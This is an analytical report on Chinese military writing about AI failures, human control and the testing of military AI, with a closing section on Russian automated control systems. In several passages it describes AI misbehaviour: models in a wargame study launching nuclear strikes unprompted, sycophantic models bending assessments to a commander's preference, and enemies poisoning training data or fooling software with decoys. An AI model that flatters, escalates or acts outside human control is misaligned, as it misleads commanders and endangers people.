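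Lim's finding about the language of the argument is better supported. Writers defend human command in operational terms, such as the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command, far more often than in terms of Party leadership, by a ratio he puts at well over 20 to 1. The essays support this, since neither Sheng and colleagues nor Rong and Hu mention the Party in making their case. The search method probably accounts for some of the imbalance, because it is difficult to affirm a commander's authority without using the word "commander". Still, the Party's absolute leadership of the armed forces rarely appears as an argument against autonomous weapons, though a foreign reader might have expected it to be the main one.

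Lim warns that the argument is still political. In the PLA, professional responsibility and Party control are not separate, and an officer who defends the commander's authority against an algorithm or a political superior also defends the officer corps. Commanders may also have a practical reason to appeal to professional responsibility rather than Party control. If the Party's leaders were to use AI to bypass disloyal officers, an argument from Party control would favour the software.

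### Repetition and authority

The 153 articles are not independent of each other. They passed through the same editorial system, and a contributor who wants to publish an essay on AI can see which phrases earlier contributors used safely. Lim therefore reads the repetition as evidence of "institutional commitment", not of sincerity. The newspaper has authorised this position for more than eight years and has not withdrawn it, even as its coverage of AI has grown. The repetition does not show whether editors or readers believe the position. Editors might even repeat an assurance more often because they suspect that readers doubt it.

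An authorised position does not have the force of an order. *Military Rules Before Algorithms*, which the newspaper published in October 2026, argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command, not by themselves. Human control likewise depends on regulations, the design of the weapon and what crews practise.

An article would bind a unit only if it reported a specific order from someone entitled to give one, such as the Central Military Commission. The order might state that from 1 March no crew may release a weapon from an unmanned aircraft until an officer of at least a given rank has viewed the target and approved the strike, and that the aircraft must return to base if it loses its link. An inspector could check whether a crew had obeyed that rule, but could not check compliance with a statement as general as "the commander retains final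 authority". The proposal by Sheng and colleagues for human review points is closer to such an order, but it does not specify a rank, a weapon or the level of confidence below which a human must review the machine's decision.

The Star reports that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in Peru in November 2024 that people, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. This is still a statement rather than a procedure, but Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, and the statement identifies both the weapon and the decision, which the essays in *PLA Daily* do not.

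### The missing link between false reports and AI

Lim's second finding is about what the newspaper does not print. PLA Daily has published about 340 articles that link AI to training data, data quality, sampling or data governance, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some are quite technical, and one warns that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets.

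The newspaper also writes about dishonest reporting. Terms for false and concealed reports appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. The Chinese term for data fabrication turned up in only six places during 2025, but in 24 between January and June 2026. But Lim found no article arguing that officers under political pressure may send false reports up the chain, and that the PLA's AI will then learn from them.

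Suppose a decision-support system recommends which of two brigades to send into battle. The first truthfully reports that 70 per cent of its vehicles are ready. The second has only 55 per cent ready, but its commander is afraid to admit this and reports 90 per cent, so the software recommends the second brigade. Someone has to inspect the vehicles to find the problem, because old readiness reports are false in the same way, and software tested against them will appear to predict them well.

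Lim applies the argument only to systems that depend on what people report, such as readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. Software that recognises ships in satellite images or tracks submarines learns mainly from sensors, so an inflated readiness report does it little harm. Systems that would advise commanders are the ones vulnerable to false reporting, and Lim thinks the leadership most wants these as it purges its senior officers.

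Lim ran several keyword searches that paired terms for false reporting with AI, training data, poisoned data and pressure to report. The matches concerned fraud in civilian statistics, data that an enemy had manipulated, or technical flaws in datasets. This is good evidence that nobody made the argument openly, but weaker evidence that nobody hinted at it, for example by demanding "truthful data" in an essay on AI and trusting colleagues to understand why.

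Lim offers two readings of the silence. On the weaker reading, PLA specialists may understand the connection but be unable to publish it, because they would have to suggest in the Central Military Commission's own newspaper that its chairman's purges encourage officers to lie. On the stronger reading, nobody in the institution has seen the connection. Lim says that open sources cannot settle which reading is correct, and he bases his argument on the weaker one.

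The timing of the articles also favours the weaker reading, but only slightly. References to fabricated data jumped just after the Commission issued disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 that condemned fabricated training results. Writers may have taken up the subject because the leadership had raised it first. According to Lim, those rules do not mention what false results would do to AI, so a writer who discussed that effect could not have defended doing so by pointing to the rules.

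Lim overstates the newspaper's importance in arguing that an army cannot address a problem that it cannot name in the place where it "thinks aloud". The PLA also has classified reports and internal journals, and an inspector can count working vehicles without any public discussion. The smaller problem is that no one can openly warn engineers that falsified results may end up in training data. An engineer who builds a decision-support system at a research institute will read in *PLA Daily* that training data must be representative, and may read on another page that some units falsify their results. The engineer has to connect the two alone, or hear about the connection through a channel that outsiders cannot see.

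## PLA Daily on how military AI fails

*PLA Daily* has printed warnings about many ways military AI can go wrong, though Lim found none about software learning from officers' false reports. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, collected the warnings from a single year in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Takagi wanted to know whether the PLA overlooks AI's weaknesses, as some American experts believe, or knows about them and is betting on the technology anyway.

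He examined every article on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023, the year after Xi Jinping mentioned intelligentization three times at the 20th Party Congress. Of about 370 articles, 132 referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. Forty of these discussed AI in military decision-making, 27 discussed unmanned weapons, 14 discussed operations in the "cognitive domain", and 10 discussed situational awareness (a commander's knowledge of where the forces are and what they are doing). At least 41 fell outside these four groups, including some on training, logistics and weapons development.

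Takagi counts the uses of AI but not the warnings, writing only that "many" articles describe dangers and "some" discuss the limits of language models, which could mean fifteen articles or sixty. The warnings cover a wide range of subjects, including unmanned weapons that escape control, unintended first strikes, and crises that move faster than political leaders can. Wang and colleagues found little on these subjects, but Takagi went through all of one year's theory articles, so he was more likely to notice a two-sentence warning in an essay on something else.

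### How the failures come about

Several of the 2023 warnings concern bias in training data, which can make a system malfunction whether it is accidental or planted. Suppose engineers train software to recognise armoured vehicles, and 95 per cent of their photographs show summer landscapes. The software recognises 98 per cent of vehicles in summer but only 60 per cent in snow. If the engineers test it on photographs from the same collection, it will score 96 per cent, and they may well approve it even though it would miss two vehicles in five in a winter war.

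An internet company can correct such a fault by collecting more pictures, but this is harder for armed forces. The writers Takagi cites point out that reconnaissance and intercepted communications produce plenty of unlabeled data, in which nobody has marked which radar echo was a destroyer and which was a ferry. Much of the data is also incomplete or wrong, and current methods look for correlations without identifying causes. The writers therefore doubt that techniques that succeeded in speech recognition or self-driving cars will work as well in military operations.

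An enemy can deliberately corrupt training data. In *Managing the Risks of Intelligentization*, a May 2020 *PLA Daily* article, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned that algorithms built on big data are still fragile when the data is "toxic". For example, a navy could have its supply boats transmit an unusual radar pulse for a year. Software that an opponent trained on intercepted signals would learn to associate the pulse with harmless boats, and the navy's warships could then use the same pulse when war began.

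Deception can also work on software trained on good data. An inflatable tank or a camouflage net misleads the software during use, so inspecting the training data beforehand would not help. A decoy that fools one drone will probably fool every drone with the same software, whereas human gunners may not all fall for it.

Xu and Yang also worry about how AI systems affect each other. Each system an army deploys makes the battlefield more complicated for the rest, and conflicts between their interpretations make all of them more fragile. For example, one unit's software might switch a jammer to a new frequency, a second unit's software might mistake the signal for an enemy transmitter, and a third might assign artillery to destroy the jammer, even though every system worked as its designers intended. Such failures are hard to find in advance because there are so many combinations to test. A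 brigade with twenty AI systems can test each one alone in twenty trials, but there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Language models predict the next word from patterns in their training text, so the 2023 writers expected random answers to questions about military matters that the text did not cover. If an officer asks how much fuel a new amphibious vehicle burns in heavy seas, and the trial results are secret, the model may give a plausible figure based on civilian boats. The officer has no easy way to tell it from a correct answer. The writers also complained that a model cannot be updated in real time. This objection is now out of date, since models can search databases and read new reports as they work. A unit could give its model the vehicle's manual, though the model would still have to detect when the manual doesn't contain the answer.

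On weapons that go out of control, one article in Takagi's survey calls for preventing flaws in design and manufacture and warns against separating a weapon completely from human control. Ordinary engineering mistakes can cause this failure. For example, designers might program an armed drone to fly home by satellite navigation if it loses its radio link. A jammer that blocks both signals would then cut off the operator and disable the safeguard. Other writers fear that a system without ethics or empathy could kill innocent people indiscriminately, and they want to keep a human in the loop. An inspector could test whether a weapon fires without approval and what it does when the link fails.

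Unlike the other failures, escalation at machine speed can happen even when the systems work properly. Xu and Yang imagine a fully automated battlefield where, as soon as war breaks out, AI picks targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and designs fast, precise strikes against them. An opponent who expects this has less time to react and more reason to shoot first, and more accurate software would make that worse. They also describe a slower route to war through misunderstanding, because unmanned submarines, aircraft and software make reconnaissance and attack hard to tell apart. A captain who detects an unmanned submarine beneath the ship cannot tell whether it is there to gather intelligence or to attack. Xu and Yang explain why someone would strike first but, like the writers in CNA's survey, they say little about what would happen next.

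### Does the PLA know that it may be overestimating AI?

Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers and limitations of AI, and that it knows its reforms could rest on an overestimate of the technology. He notes that the warnings resemble those in American articles. His evidence shows that Chinese military writers have considered the problems. It gives weaker support to the claim that the PLA knows it could be overestimating AI, because the writers who defend the bet on AI mostly think that other people underestimate it.

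Their main argument is that quantity can turn into quality. They say a neural network with enough data and neurons may suddenly acquire new abilities, and they cite ChatGPT as proof. They therefore want planners to think about the new forms of war that AI will bring and not belittle it because of its present faults. They compare those faults to the manure that 300,000 horses left on London's streets in the early twentieth century, a problem that seemed insoluble until the car made it irrelevant. Many problems of conventional warfare, they suggest, may disappear in the same way.

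The comparison with horse manure is a poor one if it is meant to answer the warnings about AI. Cars solved the manure problem by replacing the horses that caused it. Poisoned data and confident wrong answers come from the new technology itself, so an army that relies more on AI will have more of them.

Some writers in the 2023 sample expect AI to take over decision-making in three phases. In the first, commanders ask a language model about similar past wars. In the second, the model drafts reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans. In the third, AI dominates decisions throughout the battle. The writers consider the third phase likely, partly because AI had already outscored 90 per cent of candidates on the US bar exam. They also cite AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned only by playing against itself and defeated AlphaGo, which had learned from human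 games. They argue that AI could similarly learn to predict future wars without studying past ones.

AI has improved so much since 2023 that the exam results now look modest, but the comparison with AlphaZero has a different problem. Go has fixed rules, so a program can practise by playing real games against itself, but to practise war it needs a simulation, which may be wrong. Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang had explained this in *PLA Daily* in May 2020, on the same page as Xu and Yang's article. They wrote that people often use computer wargames to predict the outcome of battles, and that many of the predictions are far off. Sometimes the data, scenario or model is badly unrealistic, and the staff can correct it. Even when all three are sound, war is so random that the result of a single run, or even the average of many, may be far from what happens.

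Hu and Wang recommend giving up prediction and using wargames to explore how a battle works. They would leave movement and energy consumption to the computer and let people handle command decisions and damage. They argue that wargames became less effective as they were computerized, and note that the most famous successes, such as the Japanese rehearsals for Pearl Harbor, came before computers. They do not identify any Chinese system, but they seem to be writing from experience when they describe disputes over whether wargames are credible in actual use, and software that is complicated, slow and expensive to run.

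An April 2023 article in *PLA Daily*, from within Takagi's year, is further evidence of modest expectations. It admits that unmanned platforms have weak basic performance and little autonomy, and are not yet suited to fast, fiercely contested battles. They also struggle to operate in formation with crewed vehicles and aircraft because engineers developed them separately. The article proposes unusually concrete remedies, most of which could be measured on a test range. Ground robots should match the speed of crewed vehicles and cross the same terrain, and drones should approach piloted aircraft in speed, altitude and ability to turn. They should also hold formation and avoid threats by themselves. However, the article discusses unmanned platforms in general and does not identify any Chinese model that falls short.

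An article in the navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, is the clearest sign that someone in the PLA sees overestimating AI as a problem. In *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang Long (2024) asks naval personnel to reject both "contemptuous" and "omnipotent" theories of military AI. Zhang's argument against the "omnipotent" theory suggests that some people in the navy believe AI can do anything. The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College translated the article, which belongs to a series explaining intelligent warfare to sailors.

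In one of his pairs, Zhang argues that AI can disrupt the form of war but cannot change its essence. He says it can produce flatter command networks, mixed formations of people and machines, and swarms, and may lower the threshold of war. But he says war remains "the politics of bloodshed", and the officers, soldiers and ordinary people who take part still decide its outcome. No experiment could show whether AI had changed the essence of war, so the claim gives a ship's captain little help in deciding whether to trust a target recogniser. Zhang also expects new weapon systems to "completely change" decision-making centred on people, which makes it less clear how people will still decide the outcome. He recommends thinking carefully about the limits of AI, but describes no malfunction in this passage, Chinese or foreign.

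The institute also translated a second article from the series, on the advantages of unmanned forces. The institute's director, Christopher Sharman, says the article praises intelligent systems for increasing flexibility by removing the need for command and control. Much the same feature worries the writers in *PLA Daily* who fear weapons without human control.

### From arms races to flattering software

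The warnings have changed since 2020, when Xu and Yang wrote mainly about relations between states. They list five risks: competition, reliability, autonomy, diversification and proliferation. Competition explains why militaries buy AI despite the other risks. Xu and Yang write that the technology cannot yet guarantee that systems will be robust and predictable, but it promises a strategic advantage and no great power dares to fall behind. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, since each side prefers to field unreliable weapons whatever the other does, although both would be safer if both waited. Proliferation makes restraint even harder, because AI consists largely of software and spreads through civilian products. They compare AI weapons on global networks to radioactive material scattered around the world.

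The PLA Daily writers ask readers to pay close attention to these dangers but propose no rule, trial or treaty. Their most useful point for anyone designing a trial is that reliability depends on enemy action as well as design, because each side in a war will routinely break into and sabotage the other's systems. A laboratory test with no opponent would not show the effect of such attacks. They report no failure of a Chinese system, and they write that "some countries" may fall into an arms race.

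By January 2025 the concern had moved to artificial general intelligence, meaning machines as intelligent as people. Rong and Hu accept that it would reduce miscalculation, which some scholars regard as the cause of all wars. But they expect it to create new uncertainty, an "artificial intelligence fog", because its workings are opaque and nobody has experience of using it in war. Good intelligence could also make leaders overconfident enough to gamble. Rong and Hu also think it very likely that immature weapons will reach the battlefield, because some countries are behind others in technology. This is close to Xu and Yang's prisoner's dilemma.

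The only malfunction Rong and Hu describe comes from foreign wargaming research, which they attribute to Cornell University. In it, language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral posture. The experiment used simulated states, so it is evidence about how language models behave, not about any army's equipment. Rong and Hu want stronger oversight and AI that is "aligned" with human values, but neither can be tested until someone specifies those values and the behaviour that would violate them. A PLA laboratory could, however, repeat the wargame with Chinese models and count the launches. According to its translator, the article had no visible follow-on, and PLA discussion of AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

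The June 2026 warning about flattering models fits that turn, since it concerns software that officers might consult every day. According to Liu, the writer blames how developers train models and the feedback they collect from people. Users tend to rate an answer more highly if it agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree, sometimes even with obvious errors. The writer fears that in a headquarters, such a model would distort assessments and ignore alternatives to support a choice the commander had already made. This could lead to miscalculation, heavier losses and more collateral damage. The writer considers flattery by models far more dangerous in military use than in daily life.

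The article calls for action to keep such software from harming PLA operations, and a simple test could detect the problem. An examiner could give a model intelligence on a hundred landing operations and ask twice about each, with the same intelligence, whether to land in the north or the south. The examiner would say the first time that the commander prefers the north, and the second time that the commander prefers the south. If the model changes its recommendation in forty cases, it is following the commander's preference rather than the evidence. The test would require neither secret data nor an enemy. Liu describes a general tendency of AI models and does not mention any PLA headquarters where a model misled a commander. Liu's subject is also safer than the one Lim found missing, because it is easier to accuse software of flattering a general than to accuse colonels of it.

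*Viewing Precise Command Dialectically*, an article from the same month, warns commanders not to pursue precision mechanically or treat it as absolute. "Precise command" has become more popular as weapons and software have become able to supply more information. But a program can report a 73.4 per cent chance of success even if its data is bad, and the decimal place may persuade a commander that the figure is based on measurement.

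Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), in *Understanding the Change in Cognition in Intelligentized War*, say that algorithms automatically judge how reliable and timely a report is, remove the noise and give the commander clean information. They don't share the concern of writers in the same newspaper who, in 2023, listed false and anomalous data among AI's main weaknesses. Suppose nineteen sensors place an enemy division in the north and one patrol sees it in the south. If the enemy has set up decoys in the north, software that removes outliers will discard the only true report. Zhang and Meng expect people to concentrate on strategic judgement and leave this filtering to machines, so the commander might never hear of the patrol's sighting.

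Other articles from late 2026 deal with whether units can use AI at all. *Military Rules Before Algorithms*, published in October, says that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat power. As its title indicates, it puts military rules ahead of software. An inspector could test this remedy only if the rules were specific, such as a requirement that crews rehearse losing their data link every month. The article's historical examples show how armies absorb inventions but provide no evidence of how Chinese AI has performed.

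*Striving to Be First on the Intelligentized Track* (Zhang Xicheng, 2026) comes closest to describing a Chinese failure. Zhang writes on 25 November that some units have received new equipment but still plan operations from old experience and habit, applying the thinking of mechanized war to intelligent platforms. He adds that even the most advanced device is a "technological ornament" if its data does not flow, the parts of the force are not connected, or trained people are lacking. Much of this blames the users, which is easier to publish than criticism of a particular manufacturer's software. He also wants the PLA to move faster, since he calls intelligentization a test that it must answer before its rivals do.

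Zhang Xicheng's remedy is better than most. He warns that systems that stay in laboratories and on display stands, and never face an opponent, will not become real combat capability, though he does not say which systems are still at that stage. He wants units to build cooperation between crewed and unmanned forces, AI-assisted judgement and the use of data into all their training, and to test them in realistic contests. The PLA could check whether this happens by recording which systems have faced an opposing force that was free to jam and deceive them, and how they performed.

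The concerns in PLA Daily have shifted from AI's possible effects on the balance of power to its effects on a commander's judgement and a unit's training. A handful of articles cannot prove a trend, but the growth Lim found in articles on AI and data is consistent with one. The older fear of losing control remains. In March 2026, in answer to a question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, defence ministry spokesman Senior Colonel Jiang Bin warned against letting algorithms hold the power of life and death.

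## Chinese defence specialists on testing and trust

*PLA Daily* mostly warns about AI in general terms. Chinese engineers and military scientists are more specific in their own journals, where they describe data kept on paper, drones built without common standards and trials that cover too few situations. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, June 2024) collects such complaints. Bresnick had kept hearing in Washington that China was overtaking the United States in military AI and cared less about the risks. Bresnick says in an interview that the people making these claims could not support them convincingly, which led to about six months of reading what Chinese specialists had written (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024, *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick*).

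### How CSET chose the articles

Bresnick searched CNKI, a Chinese database with millions of academic papers, for articles from January 2020 to December 2022. The title or abstract had to mention artificial intelligence or machine learning along with a term such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". The search found about 250 articles, of which 130 were relevant. Bresnick read all 130 and based the study on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or fielding military AI.

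Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 papers, defence industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 came from companies, a ministry or authors who gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

Bresnick picked these 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they are a good guide to what specialists complain about but not to how common such complaints are. The search terms also favoured nuclear strategy. A paper on testing image-recognition software would have turned up only if its title or abstract also contained a word like "weapon".

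Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. This can exaggerate the problem, because every armed force wants better sensors, and an engineer may call for them even if the current ones work well.

### Data, sensors, links and standards

The complaints about data are the most specific to China. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy, writing about naval gunnery, report that the military still records some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it, so other units cannot train software on it. Li Boxia and colleagues note that China has not fought a war in over four decades, and that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. They think even a war would not solve the problem, because battlefield data is hard to label reliably when the enemy is trying to deceive you.

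Data from weapons trials has similar problems. In *Standardization Practice of Test Data Exchange and Sharing of Aviation Equipment*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) describe an aviation programme that had plenty of test data but could not share it properly. Nobody had defined what units could exchange, the classification codes were irregular, and there were no rules for online transfer. The team, mostly from PLA Unit 95910, wrote the missing rules and built a platform for that one type of equipment.

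Guo Yuansheng, vice chairman of an industry alliance, is the harshest critic of Chinese sensors in CSET's collection. Guo writes that they are well below the best foreign ones in quality, and that Chinese companies will find it "impossible" to obtain the most advanced technology from developed countries. Other authors mention weak underwater sensors and the difficulty of telling warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters.

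Communications affect human control more directly. The specialists complain that links carry too little data, that jamming can cut a drone off from its ground station, and that underwater vehicles can hardly communicate over long distances. Some recommend better networks, but others recommend more autonomy so that the machine needs the link less. Poor communications therefore strengthen the case for letting machines act alone, and a machine that acts alone needs more thorough testing than one with an operator watching.

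Many of these specialists also want common military standards. Two of them write that unmanned systems are developing in "scattered and chaotic conditions". If two manufacturers use different data formats, their drones may be unable to share target data. If they also use different tests, a buyer cannot tell which drone is more reliable.

### Why a learning system is harder to test than a missile

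Missile engineers can test some parts of a missile before adding others. *Guidelines for drafting flight-test outlines of surface-to-air missile weapon system* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2005), an official Chinese space industry standard, describes an early flight that checks only propulsion, aerodynamic shape and structure. Another flight adds the stabilising controls but still carries no guidance equipment or warhead. Engineers can also use physics to predict many results they haven't tested. If a missile flies properly at altitudes of two and ten kilometres, they can calculate fairly well how it will fly at six.

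Missile trials also miss problems. *Environmental adaptability test for ground-to-air missile weapons and equipment* discusses some that emerged only after Chinese missiles entered service, and attributes them partly to small samples and inadequate test conditions. The difference is therefore one of degree, though a large one.

If a missile's seeker has learned from pictures to recognise warships, its behaviour depends on those pictures, and no equation predicts what it will do in haze from what it did in sunshine and in a storm. Ten types of ship, eight kinds of weather, six viewing angles and five decoys already make 2,400 combinations, far too many for live firings. Engineers can test them all in a simulation, but they then also have to show that the simulation resembles real conditions at sea.

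If the seeker passes 300 random trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in a hundred attempts, provided that wartime conditions resemble those in the trials. The enemy will try to make them different. If engineers retrain the seeker on new pictures after the trials, it may behave differently, so they need to test it again.

The Chinese authors make most of these points. Like the writers in *PLA Daily*, several warn about poor training data and enemy deception. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang argue that nobody can fully evaluate an autonomous weapon because nobody can test it in every possible scenario, and that the trials themselves may be dangerous. Xue Ying and Fang Chao think that a system's intelligence is hard to measure, and that people will not trust a system whose intelligence they cannot verify. Others complain about cost and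 missing standards. In CSET's account, none of them discusses retesting after retraining.

Groups of machines are even harder to test. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* that a swarm has abilities that emerge only when its members work together, so it is far beyond the scope of traditional trials. Some of CSET's authors therefore want each component tested alone first and then as part of the larger system.

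CSET ranks poor standards and testing among the most serious threats to the PLA's plans, and Bresnick says in the interview that China is "in the beginning stages" of working out how to test military AI. The evidence for this is rather thin, since CSET's notes on the obstacles to testing cite only five articles, one of which is about arms control.

But later papers support the judgement. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Ability Evaluation Method for Intelligent Decision System Based on Machine Learning*, write that there is "no perfect evaluation system" for the reliability of such software. *基于UAF的装备作战试验指标体系构建方法* (2025), a paper on what operational trials should measure, makes the stronger admission that for some equipment these trials are "only equivalent to the performance test" in an extreme environment. A unit may learn that a vehicle starts at minus 40 degrees without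 learning whether it helps to win a battle. This criticism covers military equipment in general, so the testing system already had faults before it was applied to AI.

### What the authors mean by trust

In CSET's collection, Xue and Fang, who work at a Tsinghua University laboratory, write that compared with other military powers, "military intelligence in China is still in its infancy". By "military intelligence" they mean military AI, not spying. CSET thinks they may be exaggerating.

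CSET sorts the worries about trustworthy AI under explainability, controllability, reliability, robustness, predictability and bias. Eight of its 20 examples concern explainability and only two controllability. The examples are not a count of articles, but they suggest that Chinese defence specialists worry more about understanding AI systems than about controlling them. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a translated sentence about "safe" AI may concern accidents, hackers or both.

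Many of these specialists treat distrust as a practical problem, since soldiers will not make good use of a system they do not trust. But Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun warn that people may also rely on AI too much and accept its errors. More trust is therefore useful only if the system is reliable enough to justify it, which testing has to establish.

### A Chinese test, step by step

Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, described Chinese academic writing on AI and military revolution as "largely abstract and speculative", according to Shephard Media's *Deciphering China’s AI militarisation*. Some newer work is much more concrete. In September 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, issued standards for groups of drones, ground robots and boats under the title *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025). One part sets out the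 test procedure, and the part on effectiveness evaluation gives the formulas.

These association standards are voluntary, and the sixteen bodies that drafted the test procedure include the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and an agricultural company but no PLA unit. But the tests cover jamming, enemy intentions and fitness for combat, so the drafters clearly had military use in mind.

The procedure has three stages, and a system must pass a review after each. To test whether a group of drones can judge threats, for example, engineers first simulate a battlefield, including enemies who disguise their intentions. They compare the software's threat ratings with the answers written into the scenario, then add sensor noise and remove some data. In the second stage, they run the software on the computer it will use in service, still with simulated inputs, and record its delays and memory use.

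The third stage uses real machines on a range of at least two kilometres by two, with hills, woods, water and a mock town. The staff can jam radio and satellite signals. They determine the correct threat ratings afterwards, through analysis, expert judgement or reliable intelligence. Across the programme, CICC wants tests with from two to more than twenty machines and communication delays of up to two seconds. It wants them run in at least three conditions: a clear day, rain at dusk and fog at night.

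| Measure | How CICC calculates it | Threshold given as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Correct threat ratings divided by all ratings | At least 0.8 |
| Recognition of enemy intent | Correct judgements divided by all judgements | None |
| Warning accuracy | Warnings that proved true divided by all warnings | At least 0.8 |
| Speed of prediction | Time from input to output | At most 200 milliseconds |

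CICC describes the 0.8 minimum for threat assessment as the kind that usually decides whether a system can go into combat. It is a weak safeguard, because software that correctly rates 80 enemy supply boats as minor threats but gives the same rating to 20 missile boats scores exactly 0.8. The warning measure does not count attacks the system missed. A system that faces ten attacks and issues five warnings, four of them correct, also scores 0.8, although it failed to warn of six attacks.

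CICC also doesn't say how many trials these scores require. With ten trials, a system that is right only 60 per cent of the time has about a one-in-six chance of scoring 0.8 or better. That chance falls to almost zero with a hundred trials.

Evaluators then combine the measures into one score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.75 earns the top grade, "collective intelligence". The weights depend partly on expert rankings and partly on how much the scores vary among the systems compared, so the same drones could earn a different grade when compared with different systems. One formula subtracts the time when a new plan is ready from the time when the emergency began, which would make every response time negative. This error suggests that the formulas have had little use.

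Neither part measures whether an operator can stop the group, or how long that takes. The nearest work, from the Academy of Military Science, is *Evaluation of Information Usefulness in Human-Computer Interaction Based on Information Template Libraries* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which scores the usefulness of messages between an operator and an unmanned system by comparing them with a library of templates. An operator needs useful messages to supervise a drone, but a test of human control would also have to include the order to stop.

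CICC's *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) deals better with changing conditions. Institutes from the weapons, shipbuilding and aviation industries helped draft it. The standard defines reliability as the ability to keep performing acceptably when the data changes, an adversary interferes or a part fails. Developers must test extreme conditions, monitor the system for decline in service and keep a stable earlier version they can restore. When the software's confidence is low, it must trigger an automatic check, call in a person or choose a cautious option. The standard also includes tests with deceived sensors and with adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that mislead image recognition. For most of these requirements, though, developers choose their own thresholds.

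In November 2025 the institute added *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) and a standard on functional safety. The gap CSET described is therefore narrowing, at least on paper. In the United States, the defence department itself provides equivalent guidance in the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

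PLA personnel are also working on evaluation. *Construction of Intelligent Equipment Capability Evaluation System* (Peng, Ni and colleagues, 2025), written in part by researchers from two PLA units and the Naval University of Engineering, proposes judging intelligent equipment on safety, survival, performance, effectiveness, support and integration. Like the CICC standards, it is a framework for testing and does not report how any Chinese system performed.

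### Software for commanders

Testers of command software have no obvious correct answer to compare its output with. If a commander follows the software's plan and wins, nobody can know whether fewer people would have died under a plan the software rejected. Meia Nouwens, who wrote the NBR study of AI in PLA command, says the obstacles include unreliable systems, shortages of trustworthy data and talent, bias, and political risk. She reports that PLA researchers regard AI-enabled command as the next development, but a distant one.

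The PLA hopes that simulation will help make up for its shortage of combat data. According to Nouwens, better simulations would train officers who have never fought and produce data for an eventual "command brain". This is reasonable, but it creates a problem for testing. If a simulation wrongly assumes that an enemy's air defences collapse after the first strike, software trained on it will learn to plan for that collapse, and will then do very well in any test that uses the same simulation. To find the error, testers would need a different simulation or the realistic contests that Zhang Xicheng wants.

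The shortage of talent matters here too, because somebody has to notice that the assumption is wrong. In *Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise call for more trained people and for research on test standards and theory.

### Candour, fundraising or borrowed worries

Some of the complaints are hard to explain except as candour. The complaints that the PLA records data on paper and that China has not fought a war for four decades would not have come from American writing. Ye and colleagues describe a specific administrative failure and what they did about it. CSET argues that specialists writing for other Chinese specialists have little reason to mislead them, and Bresnick, like Wang and colleagues, thinks that journals may be freer than the mass media. But candid authors can still be wrong about the PLA as a whole, because many work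 outside it and those inside may not know about its most secret projects.

Other complaints look like requests for money or work. Guo represents the sensor industry and wants the state to fund companies that develop materials for advanced sensors. Xu, whose *Research on the standard system framework of intelligent weaponry* (2020) is one of CSET's main sources on missing standards, works at a state electronics company's standardisation centre. Academic papers that offer a new method also usually begin by finding fault with the old ones. Yang and colleagues, for example, say that no perfect evaluation system exists and then propose their own. Such motives don't make a complaint false, and an expert on standards is well placed to know which ones are missing, but they give authors a reason to make the gap look large.

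The worries about trustworthy AI draw the most on American debates. CSET cites an article by Zeng Zilin on how the US military is adopting AI for both concerns it lists under robustness, and for one of them it cites nothing else. A reviewer of CSET's study noted that Chinese analysts rarely discuss cyberattacks escalating into armed conflict, and that an author who did so may have been relaying American literature. Bresnick himself sees some "mirror imaging" between the two countries, as specialists in each fear that the other is ahead.

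A concern that Chinese specialists borrow from foreign work can still be correct, since a pattern that fools an American neural network may well fool a Chinese one, but it is weak evidence about the PLA in particular. The complaints about data are better evidence about the PLA itself, especially where an author names the kind of record or the rule that was missing.

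## Russian military journals on AI failure and testing

Russian writers on military AI usually start from an older technology, the automated control system (ASU, from its Russian initials). An ASU is a set of networked computers that collects reports, makes calculations and passes on orders, following rules that programmers wrote in advance. According to Luzin's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, Soviet engineers began developing these systems in the 1950s alongside the missile programme. Versions for aircraft, ships and ground troops appeared from the 1960s to the 1980s, but they were few, and the Russian army did not rely on them in its campaigns during the two decades after the Soviet collapse. By the early 2020s the army had a full range, from individual and tactical systems up to those at the National Defence Control Centre in Moscow.

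Even the most advanced ASUs apply fixed rules and, as Puranen and Kukkola put it, "do not learn". Suppose an ASU assigns each incoming aircraft to the nearest battery that has missiles left. If it keeps choosing a battery with a hill in the way, an engineer can find the rule, add a condition about hills and check that the new version works. The system can still fail badly, because war produces situations its programmers did not foresee, but testers know what each version is supposed to do.

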